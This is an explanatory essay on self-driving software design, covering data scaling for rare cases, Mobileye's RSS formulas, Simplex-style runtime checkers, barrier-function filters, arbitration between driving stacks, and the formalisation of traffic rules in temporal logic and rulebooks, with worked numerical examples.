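*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) bases a new version of the data argument on the fact that most driving situations have several correct answers. Suppose half of drivers go left around a traffic island and half go right. Even after a network has learned this, each recording of a driver going left pushes it slightly towards "left", and each recording of a driver going right pushes it slightly towards "right". These pushes cancel on average, but their random variation can drown out the small, consistent push from a rare case.

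If a rare case has probability p and the network trains on T examples, the useful signal grows as pT and the jitter as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The signal stands out only when

T is at least about 1/(d × p²)

A case ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as much data. This result is for a toy network with a single hidden layer and data in which 90% of examples are of one common type with a 50/50 random label. The paper's conjecture is that real networks do worse.

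They also cite language-model research in which error falls as T to the power of −0.1 or slower. At −0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 10²⁰ times the data. Driving may require less, since the curve that Naumann and colleagues fitted had an exponent of about −0.4, which would imply 100,000 times the data if the curve had no floor. But their study measured distance from a human's trajectory, and the error on an average trajectory could fall while the rate of rare failures barely changed.

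Separate perception training helps here because its labels are less ambiguous. Drivers may go either way around the island, but there is only one correct label for whether the island is there. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list several ways to strengthen the signal, including object tracking, maps, pretrained networks, searches for rare events and realistic simulation. They accept that their analysis "does not mean end-to-end learning can't work", and a firm with a single network can use all of these methods.

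### Where a formula exists

If someone asks ChatGPT to multiply 3,456 by 3,678, it writes a short program and runs it. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz think a car should treat some driving problems the same way. How far to stay behind the car in front is one of them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the minimum safe gap as

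d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ that of the car in front. In the worst case, the car in front brakes at b₂, its assumed maximum. The car behind accelerates at a for the response time ρ, then brakes at b₁ or harder. The first two terms are the distance it covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the car in front travels while stopping.

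Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b₁ = 6 and b₂ = 8 metres per second squared. The required gap is 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.25, or about 39 metres. The paper proves that a car that starts braking whenever the gap gets too short will never hit the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than b₂.

A network could learn a similar rule from recordings, but many of the recorded drivers follow too closely. Engineers can also adjust the formula for a wet road by changing one number. But they can't calculate the right value for b₂. If the car in front might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap grows to about 50 metres, and in heavy traffic other drivers would keep cutting into it. According to the paper, regulators should settle such values. The formula also needs accurate speeds and distances,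 which come from learned perception, and there is no comparable formula for Elluswamy's puddle.

### Testing and repairing one part

Mobileye tests perception and planning differently because only perception has a clear right answer. Two people will agree on whether there was a car ahead, so engineers can count the detector's mistakes on recordings. People may well disagree on whether the self-driving car should have given way at a junction. Planning also changes what other drivers do, which an open-loop test can't capture.

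The 2017 paper sets a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving. Validating a system against that target by driving would take 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. With separate parts, according to the paper, about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough to validate the sensing, while the planner would rely on proofs like the one above. The figure is this low partly because the paper multiplies the error rates of separate sensing channels, which is valid only if the channels fail independently.

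Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, each of which builds a full model of the surroundings. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, a third system can settle it by majority. Majority voting doesn't work for the shape of a lane, because three systems can give three different answers. For such cases, Mobileye uses a primary system that proposes a trajectory, a guardian that checks whether it is acceptable, and a fallback that takes over if it isn't.

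Separate modules also make faults easier to repair once engineers have used the log to find which stage failed. If a detector missed a cyclist, they can retrain it and rerun its tests. The 2023 essay calls this controllability, and says an end-to-end network is an "engineering nightmare" because fixing one mistake can cause others. Retraining a detector can also cause new mistakes, but engineers can use the detector's labelled test set to catch them.

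Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that a single network still requires hand-written code. Tesla, for example, needed code to remove rolling stops from its training data. They add that bugs in such data-selection code may be harder to find than bugs in driving code. Mobileye faces this problem too, since it labels objects automatically and uses Meteor to choose training clips.

### General Motors' compound design

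In March 2026, Agarwal, General Motors' director of onboard autonomy, set out a design that keeps joint training but restores some modular structure. Shared networks first combine the sensor data. One branch turns the result into readable object tracks and maps. A trajectory generator uses these outputs and the shared networks' internal codes, which can include details that the tracks and maps omit. Finally, guardrails check the trajectory.

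GM considered simply putting guardrails around an end-to-end model. Agarwal accepts that this makes the model safer, but says that engineers still can't see how the model reaches its decisions, they have no separate components to test, and the model needs as much data as before. If a guardrail rejects a trajectory that runs through a cyclist, engineers still learn little about whether the model missed the cyclist or misjudged the cyclist's speed.

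GM's readable outputs also help in training. Developers can use the tracks and maps to penalise collisions and boundary violations, so the network learns from explicit rules as well as from human driving. The company intends to base all its products, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, on this one system.

Agarwal gives no test results, and faults are harder to trace here than in a classical pipeline. If the tracks show a pedestrian correctly but the car drives badly, the fault might be in the trajectory generator or in the internal codes it also receives. The generator and the guardrails can both use outputs from the same network, so an error in that network could affect both.

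GM simulates rare events instead of waiting for its fleet to encounter them. *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (Snyder, 2026) describes Boxworld, a simplified world without puddles or potholes, where a driving model practises by trial and error. Engineers then use that model to teach the one that will run in the car. GM also alters the shapes of simulated vehicles to fool its perception system, and reports that retraining the system on these altered vehicles cut near-miss collisions by over 30%.

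### Spaghetti and scale

Waymo, the firm that Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cite as proof that engineered systems work, says that the "modular spaghetti" of early self-driving software "becomes unmaintainable at scale". If engineers decide that posture matters, they may have to change the labels, the detector, the tracker, the prediction software, the planner and the tests for each. Waymo now prefers a few large models that learn from data what is relevant. Agarwal also concedes that classical modular systems adapt poorly to new places and unusual situations.

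This is a strong objection to many small modules with hand-written interfaces, but a weaker one to the designs Mobileye and GM now describe. Waymo itself still rejects a single black box.

The argument about data is also weaker than it was. In 2016 a driving network typically learned from steering and braking alone, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua now compare to sucking supervision "through a straw". Developers can now start from a model pretrained on internet images, which will have included plenty of tractors. They can also train it to predict how the scene will change, and *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that such world modelling makes driving models benefit more from additional data. To predict the next few frames, a network has to represent the tractor on the verge even if the driver ignores it and nobody has labelled it.

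Their 2024 comparison with Tesla is also out of date. They cited crowdsourced data showing about 300 miles, or roughly ten hours of driving, between critical interventions, and said no one had reached safe autonomy through data collection alone. Tesla now carries passengers in Austin without a safety monitor, although that does not show it has reached one failure in 10 million hours.

Pretraining does less to weaken the 2016 argument about testing. A firm that can test a driving network only as a whole still needs roughly a billion hours of testing to see one failure that occurs once in a billion hours, regardless of how the network learned to drive.

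## The case for a learned driver with an independent checker

Elluswamy's puddle is hard to put into a formula, but the safe gap to the car in front is easy. A car can therefore use a learned model to propose how to drive and a separate checker to reject any proposal that could lead to a crash. Engineers then have to prove properties of the checker and its fallback, which can be small, but not of the network. This could greatly reduce the testing that a network needs when it drives alone. Waymo and NVIDIA both build cars this way, though they disagree about what the checker should be.

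### Propose, test, run or replace

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) towards a stationary queue. Its fallback is to brake at 6 metres per second squared, which stops it in 33.3 metres. The software makes a new decision every tenth of a second, or every 2 metres.

At each decision, the learned model outputs a trajectory for the next few seconds, but the checker only has to approve the first tenth of a second. It calculates where the car will be at the end of that time and whether the fallback could still stop it from there. If the queue is 40 metres away and the model plans to hold the car's speed, the car will have 38 metres left, so the checker lets the plan run. At 34 metres, the car would have 32 left, which is too few to stop in. The checker rejects the plan, and the fallback brakes immediately and stops the car about 70 centimetres short of the queue.

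The fallback works at that moment because the checker confirmed a tenth of a second earlier that it would. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, whatever the model proposes. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the argument, which is that the system stays safe if it starts in a state the fallback can keep safe and the fallback replaces every action that fails the check.

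### Simplicity controlling complexity

The idea is older than deep learning. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". His design, the Simplex architecture, pairs a complex controller that cannot be fully verified with a simple, verified one, and a monitor switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers and to update control software while a machine kept running.

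Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. A programmer has a fast program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that is easy to verify. The fast program runs first, through an interface that lets it reorder the items but not add, change or delete any. A checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If the list is out of order, or if a timer runs out, Bubble Sort sorts it. For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons and Bubble Sort about 500 billion, so the guarantee adds little computation when the fast program works.

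Driving has no such test for a right answer. Sha accepts that most control systems lack one and proposes a weaker test, which allows a command to run if it would leave the machine within the range where the simple controller can recover it. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the older laws can handle.

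In a self-driving car, the learned model takes the place of the fast sorting program. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than making the controller itself verifiable. Sha also requires the surrounding hardware and software to prevent faults in the complex part from corrupting the simple part, and to ensure that the simple part always runs in time. Even a perfect checker fails if the network freezes the processor they share.

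### Changing the driver without repeating the proof

Firms retrain their driving networks often, and a safety argument about the network itself would have to be redone for each release. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that a safety argument about the checker can still hold when the network changes. If the checker and fallback stay the same, and every command must pass the checker before it reaches the brakes or steering, a single upper bound on the probability of a safety violation holds for every possible model, including one built to cause harm. With a worse model, the car falls back more often, but the bound stays the same.

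The proof places a condition on the checker that is easy to break. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a dangerous trajectory 5% of the time, and the model offers a new trajectory whenever the checker refuses one. If ten trajectories in a row are dangerous and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

and with 50 trajectories it is 92%. Retrying is normal behaviour for a planner, so this does not require a malicious model. To avoid the problem, Wan and colleagues have the checker work out the whole set of acceptable actions first. Engineers then limit the probability that the set contains any dangerous action, and the model can pick from the set however it likes.

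### Rejecting, adjusting, removing and choosing

The checker in the queue example gives a yes-or-no answer. Its main attraction is that it leaves the model alone until the last moment, but then it overrides the model completely. If the model keeps issuing commands to speed up again, control can flip back and forth between the model and the fallback, which engineers call chatter.

A filter changes the proposed action by as little as possible. Filters often use a control barrier function, written h, which is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. For the car approaching the queue, h can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

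h = D − v² / 2b

where D is the distance to the queue, v the speed and b the fallback's braking rate. The filter limits how fast h can shrink, and lets it shrink more slowly as it approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a number that engineers choose. Working out dh/dt gives a limit on the car's acceleration a:

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With b = 6 and γ = 1 per second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 73 metres from the queue, has an h of 40 metres and may accelerate at up to 6 metres per second squared. At the same speed, it may not accelerate at all at 53 metres, must brake at 3 metres per second squared or more at 43 metres, and must brake at the full 6 at 33 metres. The filter passes on the model's chosen acceleration unchanged if it is within the limit, and otherwise substitutes the closest allowed acceleration.

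So the filter interferes sooner than the yes-or-no check but more gently, and engineers can adjust the balance through γ. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to car safety systems and to a robot that has to walk on stepping stones. Wang and colleagues say it gives smooth corrections. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) lists chatter as a drawback of filters too, so smoothness probably depends on the implementation.

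A filter's limits can also conflict. If one requires the car to brake for a pedestrian and another requires it to keep ahead of a lorry, there may be no acceleration that satisfies both. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, says that a filter therefore needs its own fallback for when the calculation has no solution. Finding a valid h is also hard. Wang and colleagues use a simplified car with only five variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turning rate), for which engineers can calculate the safe set numerically. For systems with many more variables, they recommend learning h with a neural network, which makes the checker depend on a learned function too.

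A shield removes unsafe actions before the model chooses. Suppose a planner can keep its lane, move left, move right or brake. If a cyclist is alongside on the left, the shield deletes "move left" and the planner picks from the remaining options. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shielding to reinforcement learning in 2018, and Wan and colleagues treat it as a version of their set of acceptable actions for systems with discrete states. A shield avoids the retry problem because the planner cannot propose a forbidden action. It is less suited to a network that outputs a continuous steering angle.

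Arbitration uses two complete driving systems. Each proposes a trajectory, and a third component picks one. The fallback system can then do everything a driver does, but engineers have to build and maintain a second driver.

### One check worked in full

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is the best-known attempt to write down what a driving checker should test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present it as a formal version of the duty of care in tort law, built on five common-sense rules:

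1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on right of way when another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something could be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash that you can prevent without creating a different one.

The first rule gives the following-distance formula introduced earlier. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car's response time is 0.5 seconds, and it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared before it starts to brake. The front car brakes at 8. If the rear car then brakes at 4, the minimum gap is

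20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 21² / (2 × 4) − 20² / (2 × 8) = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

If it brakes at 6, the third term falls to 36.75 and the gap to 22 metres.

Suppose the learned model plans to hold its speed 30 metres behind the car in front. A checker with the rear car's minimum braking rate set to 6 m/s² accepts the plan, but the same checker set to 4 m/s² rejects it. Once the gap is too short, RSS allows the rear car half a second to respond and then requires it to brake at the set rate or harder until the gap is safe again. On a busy road, the checker calculates an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle separately and applies the strictest, which takes little computation.

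RSS also has a formula for cars that face each other. Suppose the model steers into the oncoming lane to avoid the puddle, and an oncoming car is also doing 20 metres per second. RSS assumes the car on the wrong side brakes harder, say at 6 metres per second squared, against 4 for the oncoming car. With the same response time and acceleration for both, the two cars must be at least 112 metres apart. The checker enforces only this distance and leaves the model to choose whether to avoid the puddle.

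Other researchers have checked part of this mathematics by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that cars following the lengthwise rules of RSS do not collide. The proof depends on its assumptions, and the table shows what happens if a checker has accepted a gap of 22 metres and one of the numbers it used is wrong.

| What is actually true | Gap needed | Shortfall |
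|---|---|---|
| The front car brakes at 10, not 8 | 27 m | 5 m |
| The rear car can brake only at 4, not 6 | 40 m | 18 m |
| The response takes 1 second, not half a second | 36 m | 14 m |
| The front car is doing 18 m/s, not 20 | 27 m | 5 m |

In the first case, if the rear car accelerates during its response time, as the formula allows, it hits the stationary front car at about 8 metres per second (17 miles per hour). The last row shows a perception error. A speed estimate that is off by a tenth uses up 5 metres, and the formula cannot detect an error in the gap itself, such as sensors reporting 22 metres when the true gap is 18.

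Engineers could choose very cautious values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the extreme case where the front car might stop instantly. The formula then treats every car ahead as stationary, so the gap in the example grows to 47 metres and normal traffic becomes impossible. The researchers also accept that no rule can prevent every crash. A car boxed in on a motorway can't stop other cars from hitting it, so RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes an accident.

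### Waymo's validation layer

In December 2025 Waymo described a generative model that produces trajectories, which a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" then verifies. In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, called the layer independent and "non-negotiable" for driverless operation. The layer is supposed to act as a hard backstop if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

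Thirumalai argues that even the largest AI models hallucinate, and a car on the road cannot undo a mistake and try again. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, he says that Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. This is useful testimony from a firm with over 200 million driverless miles, but he gives no figures for how far short the systems fell. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favor Waymo because of its head start.

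The "AI-based" layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, but it also enforces hard physical and legal limits. Waymo does not explain how it combines the two. One sensible arrangement would be for learned software to estimate things such as whether the van ahead will pull out, and for ordinary code to compare the estimates with fixed limits. Wan and colleagues recommend this kind of split, with a fully deterministic comparison so that all the statistical risk lies in the estimates of what is around the car.

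Even so, Waymo has moved away from Sha's approach, in which engineers can trust the checker because it is simple. A learned checker could recognize that a police officer is waving the car through a red light, a case that a simple checker would get wrong. But engineers cannot verify a learned checker by reading its code, so Waymo has to show by testing that it works.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA's design runs two stacks in parallel. NVIDIA intends the end-to-end stack for complex situations and describes the other as safety-certified, with its own perception and planning. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the second stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this design, and eeNews Europe reports that Mercedes and NVIDIA are bringing it to an S-Class intended for Level 4 services.

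At an industry summit in September 2026, NVIDIA product director Matt Cragun explained how the car chooses between its two stacks. Each generates a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one in real time, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). Chief executive Jensen Huang had given a slightly different account in January. TechInformed (2026) quotes him as saying that in a circumstance "I'm not very confident in", a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler system.

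The difference matters if the confidence is the learned model's own, because a model that is confident but wrong would then stay in charge. Wan and colleagues give almost the same case as an example of a broken checker, a rule that waives the check when the model reports high confidence. An arbitration layer that evaluates both trajectories on their merits, as Cragun describes, does not have this weakness, but it has to evaluate driving well. If the classical stack plans to brake for a plume of steam and the AI stack plans to drive through it, the arbitration layer must determine which plan is right. A Simplex design does not need that judgement, because the simple controller takes over whenever the complex one fails the check.

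Kani also cites the CLA's Euro NCAP award as the best performer of 2025, when the safety body tested 49 models. Euro NCAP scores whole cars on crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, so its scores are very little evidence of how well the arbitration works.

### Needless stops

A checker that makes ten decisions a second and wrongly rejects one safe plan in a million will stop the car needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of about ten robotaxis in constant service would have several such stops a day.

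*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple checker can keep a car from finishing a safe drive. The checker uses lidar and a classical algorithm that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle if it is tall enough for its distance. In a simulator, the researchers placed an obstacle in the lane next to the car's, where it required no reaction, and made the learned driver miss it. Without a checker, the driver finished all ten runs. With the plain checker, which had no lane information and treated everything nearby as a threat, it finished one. When the checker could also use the learned system's lane markings and ease off the throttle for obstacles in the next lane, the driver finished seven.

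The paper also tests letting the planner try again before the checker overrides it. If the checker finds an obstacle that the planner missed, it sends the planner the obstacle's location. In a different simulator, 29 of 39 runs finished, because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough. Retrying is safe here because the paper assumes that the checker never accepts a dangerous action.

Their guarantees assume working sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car. They cover a broken-down lorry on a motorway but not a pedestrian who walks out from behind a van.

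A better fallback also helps avoid needless stops, because it allows a looser checker. Jäger and colleagues point out that a Simplex system can allow its complex controller only as much freedom as the simple one can certifiably recover from. In the queue example, a fallback that brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6 needs 25 metres to stop instead of 33, so the model keeps control for another 8 metres.

### Fallbacks in the wrong place

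The plain checker in Bansal and colleagues' experiment has only one override, a full stop. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for a plume of steam and stops in 25 metres. A lorry is following 15 metres behind at the same speed. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and can brake at 5 m/s², so the lorry needs 70 metres to stop but has only 40. Under RSS, the lorry driver would be at fault for following too closely, but the people in the car would still be hurt.

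The choice of fallback therefore involves a trade-off between simplicity and capability. Braking in a straight line is easy to reason about formally, but it can be the wrong response on a motorway or a level crossing. A fallback that pulls over to the hard shoulder must find the shoulder, check that it is empty and cross a lane of traffic, and each task brings back some of the complexity the checker was meant to avoid. NVIDIA's second stack does the most, because it can carry on driving. The Boeing 777 also needs a fallback of this kind, since an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

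Jäger and colleagues propose an intermediate design. Their system has several fallback controllers, all of which must be certified, and works out at runtime which of them can safely take over. In their tests on a mobile robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, so it is probably fast enough for cars.

Most checkers also evaluate only the next few seconds of driving. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they check for collisions and road boundaries but not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. A robotaxi could get stuck on a closed road without ever colliding with anything. Designers also need rules for handing control back to the learned model. If the car returns control as soon as the immediate danger has passed, the model may repeat the manoeuvre that the checker just rejected.

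### Shared sensors

A checker cannot reject a plan because of a pedestrian it has not detected. Wan and colleagues express this limit as an inequality. Take an action that is safe in situation A and dangerous in situation B. Let β be the probability that the checker refuses the action in A, α the probability that it accepts something dangerous in B, and δ a measure, from 0 to 1, of how well its sensor data can distinguish the two. Then

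α + β + δ ≥ 1

Let A be a street with a parked van and nobody behind it, and B the same street with a pedestrian completely hidden by the van. The sensor data are identical, so δ is 0. If the checker lets the car pass 99 of every 100 vans with nobody behind them at 30 miles per hour, it will also let the car pass 99 of every 100 vans that hide a pedestrian. No algorithm can distinguish A from B using the same data. Engineers can make the car slow down for every van, as the fourth RSS rule suggests, give the checker a sensor that detects more, or restrict the car to places where B cannot happen, such as a fenced motorway.

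When visibility is partial, the design of the checker matters more. If the learned driver and the checker use the same object detector, neither will catch the detector's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues therefore forbid the checker from using the output of any learned component that also feeds the learned obstacle detector. The checker and the detector still both use lidar data, so a lidar fault could mislead both, and the paper's guarantee does not cover that. The checker is allowed to use the detected lane markings, because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection feeds into the other. But in the experiment both outputs come from one end-to-end network, and a fault in its shared layers could hide an obstacle and shift the detected lane at the same time. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover a simultaneous failure of both.

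A checker drawn as a separate box on a diagram may therefore still fail together with the driver. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says that the safety case for a Simplex design must also examine shared sensors, power supplies, processors, communication links, timing and memory. In Waymo's December 2025 description, the foundation model that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation", so the validation layer seems to get at least some of its information from the model it checks. NVIDIA's second stack has its own perception software, which protects against errors in the first stack's network, but mud on a shared camera would affect both.

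## How traffic law becomes a working component

A checker can reject an illegal trajectory only if someone has translated the law into rules a computer can test. Legislators write for people, who can judge what counts as a safe gap, so engineers have to decide what the law leaves open. Firms disagree about whether they need to formalize the law, because a network trained on human drivers learns much of it by imitation.

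### From a sentence of law to a formula

Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code requires a driver at a junction with a stop sign and a solid white line to stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap in the traffic before moving off. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) restates this as a rule about time: whenever there is a stop sign, the car should stop at the junction until there is a safe gap.

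To turn the rule into code, engineers first split it into two duties, stopping and waiting. A driver can break either one alone, for instance by stopping properly and then pulling out in front of a lorry.

The next step is to state when the rule applies. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) writes each rule as a premise about the current situation and a conclusion about what the car must do. Exceptions go into the premise. For Rule 171, the premise would be a stop sign and a solid line, with no police officer directing traffic.

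The next step is to define the vague terms numerically. "Stopped" might mean a speed below 0.1 metres per second, and "a safe gap" might mean that the nearest crossing vehicle is at least six seconds away, though the Highway Code gives neither number.

Finally, engineers write the condition in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The main ones are "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U). *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives everyday examples, such as "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left". The two duties at a stop sign become

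□(enter → (¬cross U stopped))

□(cross → gap)

Here "enter" is true at the instant the car comes within 30 metres of a stop line, "cross" is true at the instant its front bumper passes the line, and "stopped" means stopped behind the line. In words, after entering, the car must not cross the line until it has stopped, and there must be a safe gap when it crosses.

Small errors in the logic can change what the formula requires. If "enter" were true throughout the approach, the first formula would apply again as the car pulled away from its stop and would require it to stop a second time. Even if the logic is correct, a branch may hide the stop sign from the cameras. "Enter" then never becomes true, and the car satisfies the formula whatever it does.

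### Scoring two cars at a stop sign

Suppose two cars are travelling at 8 metres per second, 17 metres from the line, and both brake at 2 metres per second squared. Car A stops a metre short of the line, waits for a second and pulls away. Car B stops braking at 2.5 metres per second (5.6 miles per hour) and rolls across.

| Time (s) | Car A: distance to line (m) | Car A: speed (m/s) | Car B: distance to line (m) | Car B: speed (m/s) |
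|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0 | 8.0 | 17.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | past the line | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | past the line | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.0 | past the line | 2.5 |

A true-or-false test passes A and fails B. Signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities, can also give the size of a violation, as Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, explain in their survey. For the duty to stop, a simple score is

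score = 0.1 − (lowest speed before the line)

where a positive number means compliance. Car A scores +0.1 and car B scores −2.4. A car that ignores the sign and crosses at 8 metres per second scores −7.9. A planner that can't find a trajectory with a full stop can therefore choose the slowest roll, and engineers can track whether a new release rolls faster than the last one. The duty to wait has its own score. If the nearest crossing vehicle is four seconds away when car A reaches the line, A misses the six-second gap by two seconds despite its perfect stop.

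The result depends on what engineers chose to measure. A third car brakes at the same rate but stops a metre past the line, which it crosses at 2 metres per second. It scores −1.9, nearly as bad as the car that never stopped, though a driving examiner would probably see a bigger difference between the two. Engineers could also score the distance past the line, but then they would have to weigh metres against metres per second.

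Manas and colleagues list other rules that researchers have written this way, including those for following distance and overtaking on German motorways, and for right of way at junctions. Encoding an entire traffic code takes a lot of work, so researchers usually start with some of the rules.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes no trajectory satisfies every rule. For example, a pedestrian may step out from behind a van when the car is going too fast to stop. The car can stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian at 5 metres per second, or swerve across a solid line into an empty lane for a second and a half. A checker that treats every rule as absolute would reject both options.

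*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled such cases. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance, and a rulebook ranks the rules. No outcome is forbidden outright, because a car may have only bad options and must still choose one.

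Their speed-limit example shows how the scoring function affects which trajectory the car chooses. With a limit of 45 km/h, the simplest function gives 0 to a trajectory that stays below the limit and 1 to any other, where lower scores are better. A car that has to exceed the limit briefly therefore gains nothing by slowing down again. A better function counts the seconds spent above the limit, and another multiplies those seconds by the highest excess speed. If one trajectory stays above the limit for 10 seconds and peaks at 50 km/h, and another does so for 4 seconds and peaks at 60 km/h, the 4-second trajectory scores better when the function only counts time (4 against 10), but the 10-second one scores better when time is multiplied by excess speed (50 against 60).

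The planner treats outcome x as at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, x does better than y on some higher-ranked rule. When the ranking is complete, the planner compares scores on the top rule and moves to the next rule only to break a tie. In the street with the van, the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a solid line, so the car swerves. Censi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an unspecified obstacle and a double line.

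A planner that adds up penalties can choose to hit a pedestrian rather than cross a lane line. Suppose engineers set a penalty of 10 points for each metre per second of impact speed and 40 points for each second across the line. If the car would hit the pedestrian at 5 metres per second by staying in its lane, or avoid them by spending 1.5 seconds across the line, the penalties are 50 and 60, so the planner stays in the lane. Engineers can raise the collision penalty, but with any fixed weights, a long enough detour across the line will receive a larger penalty than some collision.

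Strictly ranking rules can make the lower ones irrelevant. If the top rule scores the estimated risk of a collision, that risk is never exactly zero and two trajectories almost never tie, so a car would break any number of lower rules to reduce the risk slightly. Thresholds solve part of this problem. In one of Censi and colleagues' rules, every trajectory that keeps a set distance from an obstacle scores zero, so lower rules can decide among them.

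The order of the rules can also be a moral choice. In one experiment, researchers made the planner respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards the car, one of them in its lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed 12.9 metres to stop. When the rulebook ranked all collisions equally, the car swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault above those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side. The second ordering fits the idea of blame in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but it makes the impact harder. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set such priorities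 after public debate.

nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules for driverless operation in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200.

### Finding the provisions that apply

Somebody has to write those rules and work out which apply to the scene ahead. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to give much of this work to a language model.

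Researchers split four Chinese national traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of situation. They also built a tree of 227 scenario tags, such as "T-intersection" under "intersection" under "road", and labelled each provision by hand with the tags that describe when it applies. They then tested whether a model could do the labelling. For each pair of provision and tag, the model answered yes or no to whether the provision describes a scenario with that tag, a total of 70,370 questions. Every method they tested used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

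| Method | Recall: share of the correct tags found | Precision: share of the chosen tags that are correct | F1: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Fine-tuning on labelled provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Ordinary retrieval from a guide to scenario types | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| A learned anchor for each tag | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

For a provision with four correct tags, plain prompting would return about 20 tags, including nearly all of the four. Jian and colleagues think the model relies on what usually occurs together in the world. If a provision mentions traffic lights, the model also chooses "intersection" and "crosswalk", even if the provision covers neither. The fine-tuned model returns too few tags and would find only one or two of the four. Each provision has only a few of the 227 possible tags, so "no" is nearly always the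 right answer in training, and the model learns to give that answer too often.

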